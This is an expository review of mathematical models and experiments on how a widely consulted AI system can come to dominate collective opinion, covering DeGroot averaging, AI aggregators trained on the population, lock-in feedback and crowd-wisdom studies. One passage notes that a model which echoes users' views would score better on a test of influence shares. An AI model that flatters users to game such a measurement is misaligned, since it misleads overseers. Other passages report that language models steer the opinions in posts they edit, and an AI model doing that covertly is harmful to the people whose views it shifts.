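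An AI system that everybody consults fails both conditions, since it has as many contacts as there are people and puts everyone within two steps of everyone else. The rule still offers some protection. If people all start with the same opinion, they move towards the source only until β times the remaining distance falls to ε. With β = 0.05 and ε = 0.5, they stop 10 points short of the source. If their starting opinion is correct, a source that is 8 points off has no effect, but one that is 30 points off leaves everyone wrong by 20.

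ε-DeGroot is a proposal for how people could update, and it is not based on observations of how they do. Amir, Arieli and colleagues (2025), in *Granular DeGroot dynamics*, later replaced it with another approximation of DeGroot's rule, called 1/m-DeGroot, to achieve the same robustness.

### When people stay attached to their starting opinions

A source takes over completely only if people keep averaging indefinitely and give no further weight to their initial opinions. In the Friedkin–Johnsen model, people continue to give those opinions some weight, and the source's share then has a simple formula.

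Suppose everyone has susceptibility λ and gives a non-updating source a fraction β of the attention they pay to others. Tracing an opinion backwards, there are three possibilities at each step. With probability 1 − λ, the chain ends at the current person's starting opinion. With probability λβ, it ends at the source. With probability λ(1 − β), it moves on to another person, where the same three possibilities apply. Only the first two end the chain, so the probability that it ends at the source is

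share = λβ / (1 − λ + λβ).

This is the source's share of the average of people's final opinions, and also its weight in each individual's final opinion. As long as everyone has the same λ and β, it does not depend on the trust matrix among people, so it is the same whether the network is dense or sparse, equal or dominated by a few celebrities.

With a direct weight of 5%, the share grows as follows:

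| Susceptibility λ | After 1 round | After 3 rounds | After 10 rounds | In the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.5% | 4.3% | 4.8% | 4.8% |
| 0.9 | 4.5% | 12% | 25% | 31% |
| 0.99 | 5.0% | 14% | 38% | 83% |
| 1 (DeGroot) | 5.0% | 14% | 40% | 100% |

The odds that a chain ends at the source are λβ to 1 − λ, so only people's attachment to their own starting opinions offsets the source's influence. Listening to other people does not dilute that influence, because those people listen to the source too. For very small β, the source's share is about λ/(1 − λ) times its direct weight. This factor is 1 for λ = 0.5, 9 for λ = 0.9 and 99 for λ = 0.99.

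These differences make it hard to turn a cap on the share into a limit on direct weight. A 10% cap allows a direct weight of about 11% if λ is 0.5, but only about 1.2% if λ is 0.9 and 0.1% if λ is 0.99. Even if direct weight is measured perfectly, not knowing whether λ is 0.9 or 0.99 leaves the acceptable weight uncertain by a factor of about ten.

The table also shows that susceptibility matters much less in short discussions. After three rounds, the share is between 12% and 14% for every λ from 0.9 upwards. The very large shares appear only if people return to the same question many times, as they might with a years-long political controversy but not with a choice of restaurant.

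If people give the source different weights, its share again depends on who listens to whom. In a group of a hundred people with λ = 0.9, suppose 99 listen only to an editor, who gives half of their attention to an AI system and divides the rest equally among the 99. The AI system's average direct weight is 0.5%, but its share is 68%, because it makes up 76% of the editor's final opinion and 68% of everyone else's. If all hundred people gave it 0.5% each, its share would be 4.3%. A survey that asked people how much they rely on AI and averaged the answers would give the same result in both cases.

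### Forceful agents

Most sources update their beliefs at least occasionally. Acemoglu, Ozdaglar and ParandehGheibi (2010), in *Spread of (mis)information in social networks*, study "forceful agents", who influence others but rarely change their own beliefs. These may be stubborn individuals, community leaders or media outlets. In the model, people meet in pairs at random, and normally both move to the midpoint of their beliefs. When someone meets a forceful agent, however, they may move towards the forceful agent's belief while that agent's belief does not change.

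The key assumption, called "no man is an island", is that even forceful agents occasionally learn from others. Everyone then eventually agrees on a number that depends on the order in which people met. If several forceful agents have different beliefs and never update, beliefs in this model never settle. Without forceful agents, each of the n people has an expected weight of 1/n in the final belief. A person's *excess influence* is the amount by which their expected weight exceeds 1/n.

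The DeGroot model gives a simple idea of how much occasional updating helps. Suppose everyone gives the source a direct weight of β, and the source gives people a total weight of η in each round while keeping 1 − η for itself. The influence it passes to people must equal the influence it receives from them, so its share is

β / (β + η).

With β = 0.05, the share is 98% if η is 0.001, 83% if it is 0.01 and 50% if it is 0.05. The share would fall to 5% only if the source gave people 95% of its weight (η = 0.95). Slight openness to the public therefore lowers the share very little, because the share depends on how η compares with β.

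In the working paper, *Spread of Misinformation in Social Networks* (2009), the authors bound excess influence in an arbitrary network. If vᵢ is person i's expected weight, then

√Σ(vᵢ − 1/n)² ≤ q / (1 − μ),

where q is the probability that a given meeting is one-sided and 1 − μ is the *spectral gap*, a measure of how quickly beliefs would mix if all meetings were two-sided. (μ is the second-largest eigenvalue of the matrix that describes this mixing.) In a society that mixes fast, a forceful agent hears from everyone before its own belief has spread far. In a divided society, it hears mainly from people it has already influenced, so nothing moderates it. The bound is only an upper limit, and the actual excess influence may be much smaller.

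Acemoglu and colleagues also derive an exact expression, which shows that a forceful agent's position matters as well as its forcefulness. In one of their examples, six people form two clusters of three, joined by a single link. If the one-sided influence runs across this link, everyone in the forceful agent's cluster has an expected weight of about 21%, and everyone in the other cluster has 12.5%. If it runs between two people in the same cluster, the forceful agent has about 20%, the person they influence has about 14%, and the other four each keep a weight of 1/6.

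In the first arrangement, the forceful agent has no more influence than the two people it listens to. Their views reach the other cluster through it, so they gain as much influence as it does. If an AI system learns from a narrow set of people, a cap on the system's own share would not account for the influence of those people.

The paper concludes that misinformation disappears as a well-connected society grows if the number of forceful agents grows more slowly than the population and none of them has a global impact. A local preacher or a small newspaper can meet the last condition, but an AI system that a fixed fraction of the population consults cannot, because the number of people it influences grows with the population.

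### People who start without an opinion

All of these models assume that everyone begins with an opinion, but on a new subject most people have none. *Naïve Learning with Uninformed Agents* (Banerjee, Breza and colleagues, 2021) therefore lets only a few people, the seeds, start with information. The others stay silent until at least one contact has an opinion, then adopt the average opinion of the contacts who have one. From then on, they average like everyone else.

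Banerjee and colleagues prove that a seed's influence is approximately the fraction of people who hear from that seed before any other, weighting each person by their number of contacts. The error comes only from people who are about equally close to two seeds.

An AI system's influence on people's initial opinions could matter more than any amount of later reliance on it. Suppose a thousand people each have the same number of contacts. 100 of them research a new question themselves, and the other 900 ask an AI system. They then all discuss the question without consulting the system again. Its direct weight is zero in every round, yet its share is 90%, because 900 people started with its answer. The effective crowd size is about 1.2.

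Even without such a hub, one seed can crowd out the rest. Banerjee and colleagues construct a network in which nobody has more than three contacts. A small branching tree sits inside a very large ring and connects to it by spokes. Almost all seeds land on the ring. The opinion of the seed nearest to a spoke reaches the tree, and through it every other spoke, before the other seeds' opinions have spread far along the ring. As the network grows, the leading seed's expected share approaches 100%. The same network would be wise in Golub and Jackson's sense if everybody started with an opinion.

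Ordinary networks do much better. For several types of random network that resemble real ones, Banerjee and colleagues prove that the variance of the final opinion is, on average, at most a constant multiple of the best achievable. They also simulated the process on the advice networks of 75 Indian villages, which averaged 216 households. The effective number of signals was 22.4% below the number of seeds. With 20 seeds in three clusters, the loss rose to 34.4%, because the seeds in the middle of a cluster had no uninformed people left to reach. So the process loses some information in a typical village, but no single seed comes close to determining the final opinion. These simulations had no source that most households could consult directly.

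### Social power over successive issues

Influence on one issue can also affect influence on the next. Jia, Mirtabatabaei and colleagues analyse this in *Opinion Dynamics and the Evolution of Social Power in Influence Networks* with the DeGroot–Friedkin model, in which a group settles one issue after another by DeGroot averaging. After each issue, everyone sets the weight they give themselves equal to the share of influence they just had, so people become more confident if they prevailed and more open if they didn't. Everyone divides their remaining weight among the others in fixed proportions.

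Let cᵢ be person i's share if nobody gave any weight to themselves. Then a person's share on the next issue is proportional to

cᵢ / (1 − xᵢ),

where xᵢ is their share on the last one. The most influential members gain the most from the division.

The extreme case is a star, in which everyone else listens only to the person in the centre, who listens to them. The centre has c = 1/2, the highest possible value, and Jia and colleagues prove that its share approaches 100%. With two people around the centre and equal self-weights at the start, the centre's share is 50% on the first issue, 60% on the second and 67% on the third. It reaches 85% on the tenth and 95% on the 37th.

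Real networks are rarely stars, and power accumulates far less in those that aren't. Jia and colleagues applied the model to an advice network of 21 managers at an American manufacturer. The most central manager's share rose from 20.5% to 23.6%, and the next two gained less than half a percentage point each.

The same formula shows that accumulation hardly matters for a source with a small direct weight. Suppose everyone in a very large group gives the source a fraction b of the weight they don't keep for themselves, and the source listens to the group in return. The source's share is b/(1 + b) if nobody gives any weight to themselves, and it approaches b over many issues. The share rises from 4.8% to 5% if b is 0.05, and from 47% to 90% if b is 0.9. Accumulation therefore entrenches sources that already dominate, whereas a source that doesn't update can take over even if its direct weight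 is close to zero.

Evidence for this mechanism is also limited. Friedkin's experiments support the link between past influence and self-weight in small groups over short series of issues, but Jia and colleagues say that its strength in larger groups and longer series is unknown. For an AI system, only half of the mechanism seems plausible. The system does not become more confident because people followed its advice, but people who repeatedly see its advice chosen over their own judgment might become more willing to defer to it.

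### Is a deployed AI model a non-updating source?

A language model's parameters stay the same between releases. If a million people change their minds about a question, their conversations do not change the model, and the next person who asks gets an answer from the same range as before. In this respect, the model is more like a bot than any human adviser is. Random variation between its answers makes little difference in a large population because it averages out, leaving the model's typical answer as the fixed position.

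But models also adapt to the person they are talking to. Suppose a model's answer always lies halfway between its own position and the user's. Half of its direct weight then returns the user's own opinion to them, so the share formula applies with β/2 in place of β. For λ = 0.9 and β = 0.05, the share falls from 31% to 18%. In the DeGroot model, the source's share still approaches 100%, but more slowly. This kind of flattery would improve a model's result on a test of influence shares, although few people would call it good for a group's thinking.

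A system that searches the web before it answers is a forceful agent on the questions it looks up, because it takes in some of what people currently think. The more the search results change its answers, the more this reduces its share of influence. It remains fixed on questions it answers from memory.

New releases are a slower form of updating. Whether the model can be treated as fixed between releases depends on how many rounds of discussion happen in that time. Suppose a new model is released every six months, the direct weight is 5%, and people have no attachment to their starting opinions. If people reconsider a question every day, the model has practically all the influence by the next release. If they reconsider it once a month, it has 26% of the influence. Treating the model as a non-updating source is therefore reasonable for a fast-moving public debate. It is less reasonable for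 opinions that change over years, because over that time successive models that retrain on public opinion act as aggregators.

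## Models with an AI system inside the network

An AI system that only collects people's opinions and hands them back can still have a large share of influence. *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analyses this case by adding an aggregator to the DeGroot model. Two of its four authors, Daron Acemoglu and Asuman Ozdaglar, also worked on the forceful-agent model.

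### An aggregator that trains on the population

Each of n people starts with one unbiased and equally noisy reading of the truth. The aggregator has no reading of its own, and no new evidence arrives later. In each round, the aggregator keeps a fraction ρ of its previous output a(t) and takes the rest from people's current opinions pᵢ(t):

a(t+1) = ρ a(t) + (1 − ρ) Σᵢ αᵢpᵢ(t).

The *training weights* αᵢ sum to 1 and describe how heavily each person's opinion counts in the training data. They may be unequal because some groups write more, or because the developer reweights the data. The *persistence* ρ lies between 0 and 1, and a low value means fast updating. People combine the output with what they hear from one another:

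pᵢ(t+1) = (1 − βᵢ) Σⱼ Wᵢⱼpⱼ(t) + βᵢa(t),

where βᵢ is person i's direct weight on the aggregator. Its first output is the α-weighted average of everyone's starting opinion, and people hold one round of conversation before they see it.

If the network among people is strongly connected and aperiodic, everyone's opinion converges to the same number. The *learning gap* is the distance between that number and the plain average of the starting opinions, which is the best available estimate because everyone is equally well informed.

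The consensus follows from the equation s = sW, applied to the network with the aggregator in it. Let w be the aggregator's share, v the list of people's shares and B the diagonal matrix of the direct weights. Then

w = ρw + Σᵢ vᵢβᵢ and v = (1 − ρ)wα + v(I − B)W.

The second equation gives v = wz, with z = (1 − ρ)α(I − (I − B)W)⁻¹. Since all the shares sum to 1, w = 1/(1 + Σzᵢ), and the group settles on

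w(α + zW)p(0).

This is the closed form that Acemoglu and colleagues prove by a different route, as a small modification of the original network.

They do not examine w separately, but it is the number that a cap on the aggregator would limit. If everyone has the same β, the first equation reduces to w = ρw + β(1 − w), so

w = β / (β + 1 − ρ).

This is the formula for a source that updates occasionally, with 1 − ρ as the weight it gives to people. The aggregator's share does not depend on the network or the training weights, and it is larger when the aggregator updates more slowly. With β = 0.1, the share is 17% if ρ is 0.5 and 50% if ρ is 0.9.

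### Two groups and one aggregator

Acemoglu and colleagues divide the population into a majority and a minority to find out when the aggregator helps. The majority is π times as large as the minority, and a link between two members of the same group is h times as likely as a link across groups. Members of the same group have equal influence. The majority starts with an opinion of 1 and the minority with an opinion of 0, so the consensus equals the majority's combined influence, and the gap is the difference between that influence and the majority's share of the population.

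Suppose the majority is twice as large as the minority and h is 5. Majority members then give 1/11 of their attention to the minority, and minority members give 2/7 of theirs to the majority. Without AI, the majority has 22/29 (75.9%) of the influence but makes up only 66.7% of the population, a gap of 0.092.

Now everyone gives the aggregator a direct weight of 0.1. The closed form yields the following gaps for training data that represent the two groups in proportion, and for data in which the majority has 90% of the weight:

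| Persistence ρ | Aggregator's share | Gap, representative training | Gap, 90% majority training |
|---|---|---|---|
| No aggregator | – | 0.092 | 0.092 |
| 0.1 | 10% | 0.071 | 0.124 |
| 0.5 | 17% | 0.066 | 0.132 |
| 0.9 | 50% | 0.039 | 0.173 |
| 0.99 | 91% | 0.007 | 0.222 |

If all people have the same β, the majority's final influence lies between its influence without AI, 75.9%, and its training weight. Increasing the aggregator's share moves the result towards the training weight, which improves it if that weight is right and worsens it if the weight is 90%. A cap on the aggregator's share would therefore protect this population from a badly balanced aggregator but also deprive it of most of the benefit of a well-balanced one.

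A slow aggregator with representative data does well because its first output is a snapshot of what people thought before they influenced one another. At ρ = 0.9, this snapshot makes up half of the consensus. A fast aggregator soon replaces it with opinions that already overrepresent the majority. However, the model overstates the benefit of slowness because no evidence arrives after the start, so being out of date does no harm. If the answer to a question changed over time, a slow aggregator would keep the old answer in circulation.

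### Unbalanced training data

Acemoglu and colleagues prove that an aggregator everyone relies on equally makes learning worse than no aggregator if the majority's training weight exceeds π²/(π² + 1), where π is the ratio of the majority's size to the minority's. This threshold is 80% when the majority is twice the minority's size. Under these conditions, the gap grows with segregation, h. With 90% majority training and ρ = 0.5, raising h from 5 to 10 increases the gap from 0.132 to 0.159.

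Training that favours the minority can offset the majority's excess influence. In the example with ρ = 0.5, a majority training weight of 44% would remove the gap entirely. But the right correction depends on how segregated the population is. For training weights below one half and sufficiently low reliance, Acemoglu and colleagues show that the aggregator does harm at low segregation, helps at intermediate levels and does harm again at high ones. With a majority training weight of 40%, ρ = 0.5 and β = 0.1, the closed form gives:

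| Segregation h | Gap without AI | Gap with the aggregator |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0.007 | 0.040 |
| 5 | 0.092 | 0.010 |
| 50 | 0.129 | 0.156 |

At h = 1.1, the aggregator has almost nothing to correct, so the extra weight on the minority is the main distortion. At h = 50, the groups rarely talk to each other, so conversation does little to reduce the aggregator's overcorrection.

### The threshold in updating speed

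A developer rarely knows exactly how segregated a population is or which groups use its system. Acemoglu and colleagues therefore ask whether any training weights reduce the gap for every h in some range and every combination of the two groups' reliance, β₁ and β₂, between 0 and 1. They call this *robust improvement*. If the range of h starts above 2π and extends beyond 20π, some range of training weights achieves robust improvement above a threshold ρ\*, but none does below it. Their proof also shows that ρ\* is at least 1/2.

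The difficulty comes largely from not knowing who uses the system. In the two-group example, an aggregator with representative data exposes majority users to more minority opinion, which has a third of the training weight but would otherwise get 1/11 of their attention. It also exposes minority users to more majority opinion, which makes up two-thirds of the output but would otherwise get 2/7 of their attention. If only the minority uses the aggregator, it can increase the majority's excess influence.

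With representative training, a direct weight of 0.1 among users and practically zero among everyone else, the results are:

| Who uses the aggregator | ρ = 0.5: share | ρ = 0.5: gap | ρ = 0.9: share | ρ = 0.9: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 17% | 0.066 | 50% | 0.039 |
| Only the majority | 12% | 0.055 | 42% | 0.037 |
| Only the minority | 4.2% | 0.101 | 18% | 0.087 |

The gap without AI is 0.092, so the fast aggregator that only the minority uses is the only harmful case of the six. It is also the only one that would satisfy a 5% cap. Simulations in *GenAI as an 'Invisible Hand' in Opinion Dynamics* (2026) likewise suggest that a language model's effect on collective opinion depends on the social context as well as the system.

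The conflict between the cap and robust improvement is general in this model. Since ρ\* is at least 1/2, an aggregator slow enough for robust improvement has a share of at least β/(β + 0.5) when everyone relies on it equally. A 5% cap then allows a direct weight β of at most 2.6%. The limit can be much lower because ρ\* can be well above 1/2. For a majority twice the minority's size, the formulas in the proof put ρ\* at about 0.69 if h is known to be 5, but at about 0.98 if h could be anything from just above 4 to 40. At a persistence of 0.98, a direct weight of 10% produces a share of 83%, and meeting a 5% cap would require a direct weight of about 0.1%.

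Robust improvement is a demanding standard, though, because one set of training weights has to work even if one group relies on the system almost completely and the other hardly at all. In an appendix, Acemoglu and colleagues show that for any single known environment, some range of training weights helps at every updating speed. A developer with decent data on its users could therefore do without very slow updating, and would have less reason to object to a cap.

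### Local and global aggregators

Acemoglu and colleagues also compare one global aggregator with two local ones. This comparison involves two topics, and each group has first-hand information about only one of them. Each local aggregator trains only on the group that knows its topic, and that group relies on it more than the other group does. Under these conditions, local aggregators reduce the gap on both topics relative to having none. Replacing them with a single global aggregator that has one set of training weights worsens learning on at least one topic.

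The proof sets the true answer on each topic to 1 and starts uninformed people at 0, so the gap on a topic is one minus the informed group's influence. A global aggregator produces the same division of influence on both topics, so its two gaps sum to 1. The two local gaps sum to less than 1, so at least one of them must be smaller than the global gap on the same topic.

In the running example with ρ = 0.5, if people give a direct weight of 0.1 to the aggregator for their own topic and 0.05 to the other, the gaps are 0.18 on the majority's topic and 0.61 on the minority's. With a global aggregator, representative training and a uniform weight of 0.1, the gaps are 0.27 and 0.73.

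These large gaps come from the assumption that ignorant people hold an opinion of 0 and defend it like any other. If they stayed silent until they heard from someone informed, as in Banerjee and colleagues' model of uninformed agents, everyone in this example would reach the right answer with or without an aggregator. The result is therefore better evidence about topics where outsiders have confident but uninformed views than about topics where they know they know nothing.

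### Originators and conduits

If a person has a 50% share, their own error enters the final opinion with a weight of one half. An aggregator with the same share adds no error of its own, and all of the final opinion traces back to people. We can call the person an *originator* and the aggregator a *conduit*. The equation s = sW gives both the same share because it measures how much influence passes through a member of the network, regardless of where the content came from.

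The effective crowd size shows how much this matters. Take 2,000 majority members and 1,000 minority members in the running example, and let the aggregator train equally on everyone within each group:

| Case | Effective crowd size |
|---|---|
| No AI | 2,890 |
| Aggregator with a 50% share, representative training | 2,979 |
| Aggregator with a 50% share, 90% majority training | 2,645 |
| Originator with a 50% share and a typical person's error | at most 4 |

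Even the badly balanced aggregator reduces this population's effective size by only about 8%. Its learning gap of 0.173 means it shifts the consensus by 17.3% of the distance between the two groups' average starting opinions. If everyone's errors are independent and unbiased, as the model assumes, those averages are almost identical in a large population. With a standard deviation of 10 points per person, the averages of 2,000 and 1,000 people typically differ by about 0.4 points, so the consensus shifts by less than a tenth of a point. The learning gap is a serious problem only if the groups differ systematically, for instance because each has experience that the other lacks.

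A cap meant to protect accuracy should therefore count only the influence a source originates. If it also counted the influence a source passes on, it would treat the second and fourth rows of the table alike. An aggregator that originates nothing complies with such a cap but can still redistribute influence among people, so the cap has to apply to those people too. By the closed form, a person or publisher with training weight αᵢ has a final share of at least wαᵢ. If an aggregator with a 50% share gives one encyclopaedia 20% of its training weight, the encyclopaedia has at least 10% of the influence on everyone, including those who have never opened it. For an aggregator that originates nothing, the test is whether any originator behind it exceeds the cap.

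### Systems that do both

Real systems pass on other people's views and add something of their own. Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, separate the two parts. In their version of the Friedkin–Johnsen model, an AI system sits between people and rewrites what they say to one another. An opinion x comes out as

mx + (1 − m)ν,

where m is the fraction of the original that survives and ν is the position towards which the system pulls every message. They compare the system to an "invisible neighbor" with a persistent opinion ν.

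If everyone has susceptibility λ and all messages pass through the system, ν has the same weight in each person's final opinion as a non-updating source with a direct weight of 1 − m. An editor that gives 90% weight to each original opinion and 10% to its own position has a 9% share as an originator if λ is 0.5, 19% if λ is 0.7 and 47% if λ is 0.9. As a conduit, it carries everything people say to one another in all three cases. In a DeGroot network, where λ is 1, any pull towards ν would eventually give ν all of the influence. The results of Acemoglu and colleagues would therefore hold in the long run only if the aggregator were a perfect conduit.

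Current language models can change the opinions in posts they help write. Tsirtsis and colleagues asked nine models from five families to draft or improve social media posts on 13 contested topics while keeping the author's voice and meaning. They scored the opinion in each text before and after from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour). All the models introduced directional biases, mostly in similar directions, although some combinations of model and topic showed no significant bias. When improving posts, Google's Gemma 3 12B shifted them towards "in favour" on every topic except atheism.

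The researchers then used the measured shifts to simulate opinion change in a real network of about 80,000 Twitter users, with 60% of users editing their posts with this model. Average opinion changed by up to 8.9 times the model's one-off effect on people's starting opinions. The shifts were measured, but the amplification depends on assumed susceptibilities and on people continuing to revise their opinions for 100 rounds. Most of the topics also have no correct answer, so the simulations are evidence about the size of the model's share of influence, not about whether it makes people less accurate.

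Asking a system for its opinion is not enough to find its ν. Across models and topics, stated opinion and editing bias correlated at only 0.41. The models expressed favourable views of atheism, for example, but tended to edit posts against it.

ν is also not a fixed property of a model, because a platform can turn a near-conduit into an originator by changing one line of its instructions. Tsirtsis and colleagues also reproduced a feature of the social network X in which the AI model Grok explains posts, using 39 posts on each side of the abortion debate. Grok's explanations supported the pro-life posts much more often than the pro-choice ones. The difference was no longer statistically significant when the researchers removed one of the four guidelines in the platform's published prompt, which asked for "truthful and based insights, challenging mainstream narratives".

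Experiments in which language models talk only to one another also test whether they pass opinions on. *Opinion Consensus Formation Among Networked Large Language Models* (2026) reports an experiment in which the models' instructions specified the network weights and the models conversed for several rounds. Contrary to DeGroot's model, the final opinions were largely insensitive to the starting ones, which suggests that they came largely from the models themselves. However, *Characterizing Opinion Evolution of Networked LLMs* (2026) cites other work in which DeGroot or Friedkin–Johnsen dynamics fit small groups of models well.

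### Errors that return through retraining

An aggregator may also retrain on errors it introduced earlier. In *AI Contagion in Social Networks*, Bos and Bosi (2026) present their model as complementary to Acemoglu and colleagues' model. The model tracks the average size of people's errors and the size of the AI system's error, but not people's opinions. In each round, people catch a fraction δ of the errors around them. They get a fraction μ of their information from AI and the rest from one another, and resharing multiplies errors that pass between people by a factor g. A regulator filters out a fraction κ of the AI system's error before it reaches anyone.

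If the AI system has a constant error, society never gets rid of it. With δ = 0.1, μ = 0.1, g = 1 and no filter, people's average error settles at 47% of the system's. If the system instead retrains on what people believe, all errors die out when

(1 − δ)[(1 − μ)g + μ(1 − κ)] < 1,

and grow without limit when the left-hand side exceeds 1. An originator's error can thus persist in conditions where a conduit's would disappear.

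Bos and Bosi's stability condition does not support their conclusion that, at least in societies that would be stable without AI, greater use of AI requires stronger filtering. A society without AI is stable if (1 − δ)g is below 1. The left-hand side of the condition is a weighted average of this number and (1 − δ)(1 − κ), which is also below 1. Such a society therefore remains stable with any amount of AI, even unfiltered.

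In an unstable society, getting more information from AI helps. With g = 1.3, δ = 0.1 and no filter, errors grow without limit if people get 10% of their information from AI, but die out if they get 80%. This happens because resharing multiplies errors from people but not those that come directly from the AI system. The advantage would disappear if platforms promoted AI-generated content as aggressively as content from people. The model clearly shows how feedback can work, but it does not justify a limit on AI's share of people's information.

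Two of its results on network structure are more useful here. Segregation makes errors last longer without changing whether they eventually die out. And if a small core of people or platforms has most of the influence, a regulator with a fixed filtering budget achieves more by focusing on the core. The second result fits with applying a cap to the originators behind a conduit.

### The lock-in hypothesis

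The models so far leave out how confident people are in their beliefs. In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) argue that feedback between people and language models can make a population certain of something false, even if nobody is biased and new evidence keeps arriving.

In their model, everyone takes a fresh, unbiased measurement of an unknown quantity in every round. One AI system serves K people who do not talk to one another. Each belief has a precision, which measures how certain its holder is. Each person multiplies the AI system's stated precision by their trust in the system, τ_P, and adds the result to their own precision. The system does the same with each person's precision, using its trust in them, τ_M. Everyone treats what they hear as independent evidence, so people count their own earlier opinions again when the system returns them.

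The probability that everyone converges to the truth is 1 if Kτ_Mτ_P is at most 1, and 0 if it is greater. The system's confidence goes out to K people, each of whom adopts a fraction τ_P of it, and the system then takes back a fraction τ_M from each. Old confidence is therefore multiplied by Kτ_Mτ_P every two rounds. When this product exceeds 1, old confidence grows exponentially while new measurements arrive at a constant rate, so new measurements soon carry too little weight to change anything. With 100 people, this happens whenever τ_M and τ_P both exceed 0.1.

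Qiu and colleagues point out that people tend to give each opinion less weight when it comes from a larger group, so the condition may be harder to meet in a population of millions than it looks. If the system averages its users' reported confidence instead of adding it up, τ_M is 1/K and the condition becomes τ_P > 1. Lock-in then occurs only if people trust the system's stated confidence more than their own. Whether a real system adds or averages is an empirical question that the theorem leaves open.

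A cap on the system's share would not detect this failure. Even if the system took no measurements of its own, its users would lock in to chance errors in their early measurements because they count the same evidence many times, as in Dasaratha and He's sequential model.

Qiu and colleagues also ran simulations in which GPT-4.1 Nano, a small OpenAI model, played both 100 people and an authority that summarised their views to them. On all four topics, which came from an online debating forum, opinions converged near one end of the scale, at about 0.1 or 0.9. On the legacy of the American judge Ruth Bader Ginsburg, the average moved from about 0.5 to about 0.9. If the authority and its listeners had only averaged views, it would have stayed near 0.5. The shift must therefore have come from how the model played these roles, so the result is evidence more about how this language model behaves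 in a loop than about feedback among people.

Their evidence from real use comes from WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations between 167,062 users and OpenAI's models on a free website. They measured the diversity of concepts in users' messages and checked whether its trend changed suddenly when the site switched to a newer version of a model. On their main measure, which covers concepts related to morality, politics or religion, the trend turned downwards at all three switches. For one switch, the other measures gave mixed results. Among heavy users, diversity was lower after switches on all six measures, but only two of these differences were statistically significant.

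Over the whole period, the main measure of diversity fell among users of GPT-4 and rose among users of GPT-3.5. Qiu and colleagues call the evidence preliminary and say they do not know why the drops occurred. People's messages to a chatbot also reflect what they use it for, so less diverse messages do not necessarily mean less diverse beliefs.

### When people stop gathering information

These models all take people's own information as given. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, by Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, instead lets people choose how much effort to put into learning. Their effort adds to a shared stock of general knowledge, but accurate personal advice from AI gives them less reason to learn. If the advice is accurate enough and effort is sensitive enough to it, general knowledge eventually vanishes, although the advice remains good. Welfare is generally highest when the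 advice has an intermediate level of accuracy.

In *Human–AI Co-Evolution and Epistemic Collapse*, Wu, Kang and colleagues (2026) find a similar tipping point in a simple simulation that links human cognition, data quality and model capability. As people rely more on AI, the system can move to a state with little diversity and poor performance.

Influence shares don't reveal this kind of decline, because they can stay equal while every source becomes less accurate. If each person's error variance doubles because people have stopped checking things for themselves, the squared error of the group's opinion also doubles, but every share stays the same.

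## Experiments on groups with central and equal influence

In an experiment, researchers can decide who sees whose opinion, ask questions with known answers, and measure a group's error before and after its members influence one another. They can therefore test directly whether a group does worse when one person has a large share of influence. The results only partly match the theory, mainly because people's starting estimates are usually biased.

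### Social influence and lost diversity

The best-known experiment on social influence and group accuracy had no central person. In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011) put 144 students in Zurich into groups of 12. The students answered six questions about Swiss geography and crime, such as how many murders the country recorded in 2006, and estimated each answer five times. On two questions they learned nothing about the others' estimates, on two they saw the group's average after each round, and on two they saw everyone's estimates. They earned money for coming within 40% of the truth, but not for agreeing with one another.

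Seeing other people's estimates greatly reduced the diversity of opinion without significantly changing the group's error. The truth also ended up closer to the edge of the group's range of answers. Lorenz and colleagues measured this by counting how many of the 12 estimates lay above the truth and how many below, and taking the smaller number, which is 6 if the truth lies in the middle. Social influence lowered this number by about one, and the students became more confident. Anyone consulting such a group could easily have taken the close agreement of a dozen fairly confident people for stronger evidence than it was.

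Despite the paper's title, lost diversity is not the same as lost accuracy. For any set of estimates,

average squared error of the individuals = squared error of their mean + variance of their estimates.

Suppose the truth is 100 and three people estimate 60, 90 and 120. Their mean is 90, which has a squared error of 100, and the variance of their estimates is 600. The average individual squared error is the sum of the two, 700. If all three converge on 90, the group's squared error stays at 100, but the average individual squared error falls to 100. So if a group loses diversity while its collective error stays the same, its members must have become more accurate on average. *The Network Dynamics Of Social Influence In The Wisdom Of Crowds* (Becker, 2018) reports that Farrell's 2011 reanalysis of the Zurich data confirmed this. Becker's simulations suggest that the Zurich experiment was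 too small to detect a modest improvement in collective accuracy.

### A star and a network of equals

Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017), in *The Network Dynamics of Social Influence in the Wisdom of Crowds*, varied the structure of the network. They recruited 1,360 people online and ran 13 trials. Everyone estimated quantities such as the calories in a meal, the number of sweets in a jar and the percentage of people in a photograph who wore hats, then revised each estimate twice. In each trial, 40 people formed a network in which everyone had four contacts. Another 40 formed a star, in which 39 people saw only the estimate of one randomly chosen person, who saw the average of their estimates. A further 320 people, in eight control groups, revised their estimates without seeing anyone else's.

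The table gives the error of the group's mean, in standard deviations of people's first estimates:

| Group | Before | After two revisions | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal network | 0.69 | 0.62 | −10% |
| Star, centre pulling towards the truth | 0.56 | 0.32 | −43% |
| Star, centre pulling away from the truth | 0.84 | 1.01 | +19% |
| No contact | 0.69 | 0.68 | not significant |

A central person could pull the group towards the truth without being more accurate than the group. If the truth is 100 and the group's mean is 90, a central estimate of 120 pulls the mean in the right direction, at least at first. Across all questions, the star network did not reliably improve the group's mean or median. The equal network's gains were smaller but more dependable, with an improvement in 12 of the 13 trials.

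Becker and colleagues do not report influence shares, but their data allow a rough estimate. People whose revisions fell between their own estimate and their contacts' average gave that average a weight of 37% in the first revision and 26% in the second. With these weights, the central person's first estimate in the star network makes up about 44% of everyone else's final estimate (0.74 × 0.37 + 0.26 × 0.63). In the equal network, each person's share is about 2.5%. The effective crowd size is therefore about 5 in the star network and 40 in the equal network.

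This comparison of two extremes provides little evidence about a cap of 5%. If one of 40 unbiased people had a share of 5% instead of 2.5%, the group's expected squared error would rise by less than 3%. No experiment of this size could detect the difference. A 5% share does a lot of harm only when thousands of people's errors could otherwise have cancelled one another out.

The improvement in the equal network's mean is surprising, because averaging leaves the mean where it started if everyone gives their contacts the same weight. But the more accurate people revised their estimates less and so kept more influence. This held even after Becker and colleagues allowed for how far each person had been from their contacts' average (a partial correlation of 0.25 between error and size of revision). Groups in which this tendency was stronger also improved more, with a correlation of −0.71 between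 the strength of the tendency and the change in the group's error.

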